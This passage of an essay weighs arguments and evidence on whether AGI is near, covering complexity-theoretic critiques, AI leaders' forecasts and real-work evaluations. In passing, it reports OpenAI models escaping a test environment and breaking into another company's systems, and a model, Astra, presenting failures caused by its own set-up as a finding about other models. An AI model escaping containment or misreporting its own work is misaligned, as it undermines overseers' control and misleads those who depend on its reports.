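Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The last term, ε(n), is a small margin that depends on n, the length of the situation's description. If 4 out of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one is not negligible.

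Van Rooij and colleagues then introduce a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of data in which each item is labeled 0 or 1. They are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and they have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

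Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance data, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and repeat this enough times to rule out luck. If the best program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist; otherwise none does. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly.

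*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof runs it on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data that has nothing to do with people. A method could fail on that data and still learn human behaviour very well. Similarly, nobody can quickly guess a bank PIN that a machine chose at random, but a thief who knows that people like to use birthdays will often guess a PIN that a person chose.

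Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks computers can already do. Nothing in its mathematics refers to human behaviour, so anyone could replace "AGI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that this is intractable too, although computers have been able to do it since 2012. By the same reasoning, no machine could learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

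One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to carry out very complicated procedures, such as using a pencil and a secret random key to encrypt a message in a way that no learning method could predict. Guerzhoy replies that this failure is uninteresting because it depends on hiding the key from the learner. A sound proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for learning methods suited to particular kinds of data, as certain neural networks are to photographs.

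Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof AGI is inevitable. Their paper is therefore still a fair reply to anyone who says AGI is certain to come. But the promise requires only that AGI be likely, and people reasonably call many things likely without proof.

The success of AI systems in 2026 does not directly refute the theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues expect machines to look impressive and then fail under stricter tests. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This makes their conclusion hard to test, because they can always attribute a good result to a weak test.

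The theorem also doesn't match the promise, because it is about behaving like a person, and curing a disease doesn't require that. In the puzzle games, Astra needed about half as many actions as the median successful player. If hardly anyone plays that efficiently, Astra was very good at the games despite being bad at imitating people.

### Complex systems and non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that the nature of living things makes AGI impossible. They say that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. Faster computers would not help, because they would still have no adequate model to run.

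Their central idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from an article on economics by Ole Peters. A gambler starts with £100, and each coin toss multiplies the money by 1.5 or by 0.6. After one toss, the average over many gamblers is £105, so the bet looks good. But one win and one loss leave a gambler with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Someone who keeps playing typically loses about 5 per cent per toss, even as the average over all gamblers keeps rising.

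Machine learning relies on future data resembling the data used in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new kinds of situation, so a model's excellent record doesn't guarantee that it will keep doing well. This is true, but it doesn't show that the model must fail. People also learn from the past and face new situations with no guarantee that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain does cope, without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability.

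A common reply is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are not trying to do that, and a calculator does arithmetic without a model of a brain. The main question is whether general intelligence, unlike arithmetic, requires a model of the whole human system. Landgrebe and Smith claim that it does, but they do not fully prove it.

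Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that models will not cope with material missing from their training if evaluators keep it hidden and constantly renew it. Astra's 2026 results count somewhat against this, because it learned games without instructions and contributed to a proof that nobody had published. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and number theory have fixed rules, unlike a hospital ward or a marriage. ARC Prize's own warning that its games are small, closed worlds gives that reply some support.

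Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests that companies use to show progress. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests software repair. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official answers from memory.

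Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks cannot prove their case, and that a model may still have an ability even if a test overstates it.

Even if the critics are right that AGI is a myth, AI could still deliver much of what people hope for from AGI. The critics accept that mathematics can model parts of a complex system for limited purposes. A drug designer, for example, needs a good model of one protein and how a molecule binds to it, not a model of the whole patient.

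### Anthropogenic debt

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that AI models get credit for work that people have done. He writes that a runner who rides in a car to within a few feet of the finish and then walks over the line has not run a marathon. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the prompt, but only one by the machine, which is to adjust its parameters until its output fits the goal. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

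One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 trial in which researchers compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the trial measured the skill of the people who wrote the prompts.

Roitblat distinguishes well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Chess is well-structured because the moves are fixed and everyone knows what winning is. Slowing climate change is ill-structured, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to try and how to tell whether it worked. Roitblat says that when AI succeeds at an ill-structured problem, a person has usually first turned it into a well-structured one.

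Some problems also need an insight, a new way of seeing them. If you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two adjacent squares? A computer could try one arrangement after another. The insight is that every domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. The same reasoning works for a board of any even size, while a computer using trial and error would have to start again for each one.

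Roitblat claimed in 2025 that current models could reproduce insights that people had already written down but could not solve insight problems with no known answer. Astra's part in the prime number proof is evidence against this claim, because nobody had written the answer down. The evidence isn't conclusive, since mathematicians had chosen the problem and knew what a solution would look like. Improving a known bound may also have required a smaller change of perspective than Roitblat has in mind.

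The ARC-AGI-3 games are a closer test of Roitblat's view that people always supply the structure. Nobody told Astra the rules or the goal, and it still solved most of the games with ARC Prize's minimal software. But its near-perfect score depended on software that OpenAI's engineers had built around the model. Models still rely on structure that people supply, then, but this reliance seems to be shrinking. As Roitblat insists, a score cannot show how a model succeeded, and a developer might have trained it on many similar games.

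People also rely on structure that others supplied. Einstein did not invent the geometry he used in general relativity, and he learned physics from teachers and books. If relying on borrowed structure ruled out intelligence, hardly any scientist would count as intelligent. Roitblat could answer that Einstein also framed the problem in a new way, which Roitblat says machines cannot do.

If a model needs people to frame problems for it, that matters more to whether it counts as AGI than to whether it can help solve humanity's problems. When a biologist frames a problem and a model solves the rest, the patient gets the same medicine as if the model had done both. But the need for skilled people to frame every problem would limit how fast such solutions could arrive.

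Roitblat thinks AGI may be achievable, but only after discoveries that nobody can predict, so he belongs with the critics who consider AGI remote rather than impossible.

### A story that serves interests

The last version of the myth claim is about the people who promise AGI. Hanna and Bender argue that these people mostly define AGI in ways that suit their own economic arrangements. They cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. This is the most exact definition they discuss, and it doesn't mention any mental ability.

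They also call AGI a cover for "abandoning the current social contract", meaning that grand promises about the future give leaders an excuse not to deal with present needs. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, said that AI will "crash wages" but make goods almost free. Altman suggested that everyone could own a share of an AGI's computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute". Hanna and Bender reply that a chance to direct a supercomputer would not meet a person's needs. This is a good objection, since a tenant cannot use computing time to pay the rent unless someone wants to buy it.

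They go too far when they write that many people who focus on AGI think society should abandon all other scientific and socially beneficial pursuits. Neither Andreessen nor Altman says this in the cited remarks, and Zuckerberg, who promises superintelligence, also funds research on disease.

Others extend the charge to people who warn about AGI. A warning that a product could end the world does suggest that the product is powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about extinction risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, notes that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are building the systems they warn about.

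The journalist Will Douglas Heaven makes the most detailed argument in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an MIT Technology Review article that compares belief in AGI with conspiracy thinking. He writes that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive when events go wrong, a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world.

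Heaven finds all of these in talk about AGI. Insiders speak as if they know something others have not yet seen, and they expect a machine to rescue humanity from its problems. He also writes that when GPT-5 disappointed many believers in the summer of 2025, they predicted that AGI would arrive later rather than concluding that it was out of reach.

Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking at McMaster University in Canada, gave Heaven an extreme example of how a belief can persist despite contrary evidence. He had studied an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

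Conspiracy theorists usually imagine a powerful group behind the scenes. Heaven suggests that here the group is the technology leaders who promote AGI and profit from it. One senior AI executive told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if AGI were any further off, and there would be little point if it were much closer.

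Heaven says that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and that the analogy is imperfect. He doesn't deny the field's real results. His comparison is about how people hold the belief, and someone can hold a true belief in a bad way.

Heaven's own history of the idea also counts against the simplest version of the claim that people believe in AGI out of self-interest. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". When Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, people at conferences still rolled their eyes. Early believers held this view when it hurt their reputations and brought in little money, so self-interest cannot explain where the belief came from, though it may well explain why it spread so widely once investors arrived.

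Not all of today's believers in AGI have an interest in promoting it. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks that it may be about five years away, that it will probably kill everyone and that companies should stop building it at once. He told Heaven that the sceptics are the ones taking their view on faith.

### What a motive can show

A common reply to the interests story is that having a motive for saying something does not make it false. A car dealer who says the engine is sound wants to make a sale, but the engine may still be sound. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, but their introduction promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the critics. Sceptics have interests too. Hanna and Bender, for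 example, end their article by recommending their own book.

A speaker's motive affects how much weight a statement deserves. Suppose a chief executive would say "AGI is near" with a probability of 95 per cent if it were true and 90 per cent if it were false. A listener who thought the claim was 50 per cent likely to be true should move only to about 51 per cent on hearing it, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) is 0.51. The numbers are invented, but they show that a strong motive makes the statement almost useless as evidence without making it evidence for the opposite. The listener has to look at test results and forecasts by people who are not selling anything.

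The argument about interests is therefore a reason to ignore company leaders' speeches, but it doesn't weaken any of the promise's four premises. It would be more damaging if these leaders' word were the only evidence that AI is improving. Their word was never quite the only evidence, and it plainly isn't now that outside evaluators such as ARC Prize publish their own results.

### Whether anything could refute the promise

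Heaven says that it is "impossible to debunk a shape-shifting idea like AGI". He cites Goertzel, who doubts that language models will become human-level AGI but adds that "you can't prove it's not true". Heaven is right about the bare claim that AGI will come one day, since no number of years without AGI could refute it.

The promise is more specific because it includes the word "soon". If, by the end of 2031, no system meets a definition fixed in advance, the promise will have failed on that definition. Its vague wording is a weakness, but a listener can fix that by asking for a date and a test.

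Moving a forecast back after bad news, as believers did after GPT-5, can be rational. Someone might give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 30 per cent chance between 2028 and 2031, and a 20 per cent chance later or never. If 2027 ends without AGI, they should rule out the first possibility and scale up the other two. The chance of AGI by 2031 becomes 30/50, or 60 per cent, and the chance of "later or never" rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

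An honest believer's doubt therefore doubles when the date passes. Heaven's comparison would be justified if believers changed the date each time and never became less sure that AGI is close. He gives no figures showing whether believers became more doubtful after GPT-5 or changed the date and stayed just as sure.

The same standard applies to the critics. Van Rooij and colleagues attribute every human-like result to weak testing, which shields their conclusion from contrary evidence in much the way Heaven describes. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is more open to disproof, because a model that kept succeeding on new, hidden and open-ended tasks would count against it.

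## What AI company leaders say

In the autumn of 2026, some leaders of AI companies said that AGI had arrived, while others expected it within two or three years. Earlier that year, Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, argued that language models would never reach AGI. The remarks in the last three rows of the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the people who made them may have changed their minds since.

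| Name | Company | Claim | Definition used | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | AGI has arrived | None given | September 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | The "AGI era" has begun | None fixed; he calls AGI "fuzzy" | September 2026 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" | None; he calls AGI a marketing term | December 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | AGI in two to three years | Every cognitive capability of the human mind | October 2026 |
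| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | One to three years | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | February 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | Human-level, including a grasp of the physical world | January 2026 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Not "anytime soon" | The one in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI | 2025 |
| Marc Benioff | Salesforce | Talk of AGI is "hypnosis" | None given | 2025 |
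| Arthur Mensch | Mistral AI | Does not believe in AGI | Something like a god | April 2024 |

### Huang and Altman on whether AGI is here

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In March, he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). On an earnings call on 26 August, he said AGI made no sense as a goal because AI had already reached it for some tasks. Eleven days later, he announced that AGI had arrived, in response to news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*).

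Altman's position is less clear. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in Futurism). By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". In early 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* (2026).

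Sam Altman has also been inconsistent about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to understand or control. In July 2026 he said that it had arrived (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). On a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). At least one of these statements must be inaccurate, because the second implies that the singularity had not yet arrived.

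The July claim came days after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An expert quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) said the break-in did not prove the claim.

Altman's narrower forecasts have done better. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". In late 2025, Fortune reported, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The result fits both forecasts well, and the second came true years early.

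Brockman, who welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at Astra's launch, also backed off when they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he said the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Both OpenAI leaders have therefore described AGI as something spiritual, which cannot be tested.

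### Hassabis and Amodei on how soon it will come

Hassabis changed his forecast more than anyone else in the table. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. In April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, give or take a year. By October his forecast was two to three years. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported the later forecasts in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

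Part of any such change is just the passage of time. Five to ten years from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036. If Hassabis had kept those dates, by October he would have said a little over four to a little over nine years. His new forecast instead means late 2028 or 2029, so the early end of his range is now more than two years earlier and the late end more than six years earlier.

澎湃新闻 attributes the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to begin its first human trial by the end of the year. This is weak evidence about AGI, because a program that designs drugs can be as narrow as AlphaGo.

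Amodei describes AI progress as a smooth process and doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. In *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he says the cognitive ability of AI doubles every 4 to 12 months, depending on the measure. His own milestone is a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

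*Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, a summary of Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that he put artificial general intelligence one to three years away and gave it a 90 per cent chance within ten years. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is large for a forecast of one to three years.

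Amodei's predicted date has moved slightly later, while Hassabis's has moved earlier. In Paris in early 2025, Amodei said that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. His February 2026 forecast of one to three years means 2027 to early 2029. The two men's forecasts were several years apart in January 2026, but by October the late end of Amodei's range overlapped with the early end of Hassabis's.

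### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build a different kind of AI. He thinks language models succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He says that these models can pass the bar exam, but that nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

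Yann LeCun argues that to act sensibly, a system has to predict what its actions will lead to, which requires a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave and what causes what. He says text alone cannot supply one, because a small child takes in far more information through the senses than the public internet holds as text. He made this comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). AMI Labs hopes to build systems that learn world models from video.

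The first step of LeCun's argument is hard to dispute. A person who carries a full cup across a room has to expect that tilting it will spill the coffee. The third step is much less certain, because more information is not necessarily more useful. Most of what a child sees in an hour is the same room, whereas a page of a physics textbook condenses thousands of experiments. LeCun needs to show that text leaves out something essential that no amount of reading could make up for.

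In New Delhi, LeCun called AGI overhyped and said that the real revolution would be AI that helps people think and plan better. He does not reject human-level AI as a goal, however, and still considers it possible by another route.

### Mensch, Benioff and Nadella on the word itself

Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, objected to the idea of AGI. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times, adding that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI. The remark appears in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025), but it dates from at least April 2024, when Fortune first published a version of that article. The argument is weak because a machine could do most intellectual work without being like a god. In the same interview, Mensch said AI would change people's jobs in about two years rather than ten.

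Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells business software, called AGI marketing "hypnosis" in 2025 and said he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who hyped it. Nadella, the head of Microsoft, dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called the term "outdated". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* (about January 2026) collected these remarks as signs that the industry was backing away from the promise of AGI, and concluded that language models could not reach it.

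Leaders' retreat from the term AGI did not last. Huang declared in March and again in September that AGI had arrived, and Brockman announced an AGI era. But Gizmodo was right that leaders had become less willing to commit to the term. In September 2026, Information Age quoted Altman calling AGI "very poorly defined" and irrelevant.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes would disappear if the speakers defined AGI the same way. In August 2026 Huang said, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*. In January Hassabis had said that AGI must have "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all". Both could be right, because a model that matches people at a thousand tasks and fails at ten would be AGI by Huang's standard but not by Hassabis's. To find out whether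 they disagree about the model itself, someone would have to ask both whether Astra can do a specific task.

A shared definition of human-level intelligence would not settle whether large language models (LLMs) can reach it. In the spring of 2026, Brockman discussed how far text models could go and said, "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. LeCun had said in January, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs." Under any reasonable definition they agreed on, one of the two men would be wrong.

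Even this dispute is partly about definitions. LeCun's objection applies most strongly to models trained only on text, but developers now also train language models on images and on practice at using software. If such a model became an AGI, Brockman could say that a text model had done it, while LeCun could reply that it had needed more than text. To make a fair bet, they would have to define "language model" as carefully as "AGI".

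Nadella's forecast also depends heavily on how AGI is defined. He said that AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" would not come soon. If he meant the $100 billion profit test in the leaked agreement, he was forecasting profits, and he could be right even if a machine surpassed every living scientist.

The argument over whether AGI is already here is mostly about how to define it, while the argument over how far language models can go is mostly about facts. The argument over when AGI will come involves both, as Hassabis and Amodei showed at Davos.

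### The Davos exchange of January 2026

Hassabis and Amodei spoke together at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in a session called "The Day After AGI". The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, began by asking whether they stood by the dates they had predicted earlier, and both more or less did. LeCun spoke at a separate event in the town.

Amodei expected models to become good at writing code and doing AI research, and companies to use them to build the next models, so that each generation would arrive faster than the last. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He conceded that AI could not speed up some parts of this process, such as making chips and training models, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer than a few years.

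Hassabis agreed about coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. He was less sure about the natural sciences, where checking can take longer. A chemist, for example, may have to make a predicted compound and test it to find out whether it works. He also thought that models could not yet come up with a good question or theory, which he considered much harder than solving an existing problem. He expected that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. At another talk that week, he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, citing gaps that included long-term memory and learning from a few examples.

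In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said that his difference with Hassabis "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". That is a factual disagreement, but part of the gap comes from definitions. Hassabis's AGI includes working robots, while Amodei expects a revolution in robotics one to two years after what he calls a "country of geniuses", according to *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expects the country of geniuses in one to three years, so adding the delay gives two to five years for something closer to what Hassabis means. Hassabis's estimate at the time was five to ten years, so the two ranges met at five.

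Events since then have partly supported Amodei's view of the loop. Fried reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra was the company's first model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models. But the loop has not fully closed. In December Altman still described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, as a button that nobody had yet pressed.

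Amodei's most specific forecast at Davos was that models "might be" six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. Kahn's article reported this without those qualifications, as a prediction that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

In October 2026, Altman recalled a day when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped working inside the company. His host, John Collison, joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, and Altman replied, "I mean, not all the way" (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's engineers had clearly come to depend on the agent, though one anecdote can't show how much, and the company still employed them.

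Mathematics advanced quickly, as both men had expected. The Navier–Stokes result is a striking example, but both it and Astra's prime number proof answered questions that people had posed, so Hassabis's main doubt remains. Even so, he cut his forecast to two or three years, apparently because he now thinks the missing pieces are closer or matter less.

LeCun's position has done worst on agents. In February he said that agentic systems "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions" and that language models can't make such predictions. In September OpenAI demonstrated Astra formatting a contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court. Either language models can predict the consequences of their actions well enough, or useful agents don't need to. LeCun could fairly reply that a booking form is far more predictable than a kitchen. His challenge on robots still stands. According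 to 龙玥's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman himself said in the summer of 2026 that robotics was two to three years from its ChatGPT moment.

### Positions and business interests

Some leaders would clearly profit if people believed that AGI was near. In a September post, Huang mentioned more than 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and another 400,000 about to come online. Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI suited a company that needed ever more money and computing power, as Futurism pointed out. Anthropic was raising money at a very high valuation when Amodei spoke at Davos.

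Other leaders gain by dismissing AGI. Under the original contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so Nadella had a good reason to say that OpenAI had not reached it. Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which is easier to argue for if AI will not outsmart people, and Hogg suggests that this may have shaped his view. LeCun now runs a company that will be worth far more if language models fail. Benioff may worry that customers would put off buying software if they expected an AGI to replace it, though this is a guess about his motives.

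Business interest is a poor predictor of what AI company leaders say about AGI, because the same interest can lead to opposite claims. Huang said in August that AGI was senseless as a goal and in September that it had arrived, and he used both statements to argue for more chips.

Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain what Google's leaders say. Google competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet in January Hassabis said that AI was nowhere near AGI while his rivals were saying that it was close. He may have less need to impress investors because Google's other businesses pay for DeepMind's research. But that would not explain why he had sharply shortened his forecast by October, or why Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago.

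LeCun held his view before he had a company to promote. It made him unpopular at Meta, where Zuckerberg was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for language models, and it contributed to his decision to leave. His opinion seems to have led to his company, rather than the other way round, but he now has more to lose by changing his mind.

Several leaders have also called for changes that would slow their own companies. At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Amodei said that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. Amodei argued that his company could not slow down alone while China was building the same technology, and he wanted the United States to stop selling chips to China. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September Altman was saying that safety, not business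 pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further and called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may get and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week later Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". A company that only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to say this, but a cynic could point out that a shared limit would help the companies already ahead.

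Spending can be a better guide than speeches to what company leaders expect, because a wrong forecast can then lose them money. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei answered that a company that buys even one year too early can go bankrupt, even if it is right about where the technology is heading.

Anthropic's own growth shows the risk. Its revenue rose from $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025. If it kept growing tenfold each year, which Amodei said would be "crazy", it would reach $100 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The company could then easily pay for $300 billion of computing power ordered for 2027. But if growth came a year late, its 2027 revenue would be $100 billion, a third of the bill. Amodei's caution about buying suggests that he takes seriously the possibility of a delay of a year or more, even though he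 talks about one to three years.

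## How soon AGI is expected, and how good the forecasts are

The second premise of the promise is that AGI will exist by the end of 2031. Most company leaders predict that it will arrive by then, but their predictions are weak evidence, and better evidence was available by late 2026. Evaluators had started to give AI systems real work and grade it as a demanding employer would. Forecasters had published dates based on surveys, models and trend lines. Enough older predictions had also passed their dates to show who tends to be wrong and in which direction.

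### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. There is no partial credit, so an animation that stops halfway counts as a failure.

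In October 2025 the best AI agent passed 6 of the 240 paid projects, or 2.5 per cent. GPT-5 passed 1.7 per cent, although Hendrycks and colleagues had scored it at 57 per cent on their measure of ten mental abilities, where 100 per cent represents an educated adult.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, or about 99 of 240 projects. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored about 21 per cent.

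Mazeika and colleagues' index leaves out jobs that need physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client, and most jobs involve at least one of these. Every project also came with a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. A client who used Fable 5.2 would still have to check everything, because six projects in ten would fall short and nobody can know in advance which ones. But the index leans towards visual work, where models are weak, so they might have scored higher on writing or programming jobs.

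### Work inside a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that by October Epoch had tried six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

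Epoch grades each piece of work against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these requirements on average. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job.

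Astra made one of its mistakes in an experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. A careful research assistant would probably have looked into so many blank answers before drawing any conclusion.

Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that newer models did better in November but still failed to meet Epoch's standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The benchmarks did not show this difference, which would matter a great deal to an employer. Hong also found that models tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work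 by people.

These averages slightly understate progress, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. But 11 tasks at one small research group are weak evidence about fields such as accountancy or nursing.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap in programming. According to its *Notes* in March 2026, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. Automatic test scores alone can therefore make an agent look about twice as useful as it is.

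### Inventing a training method

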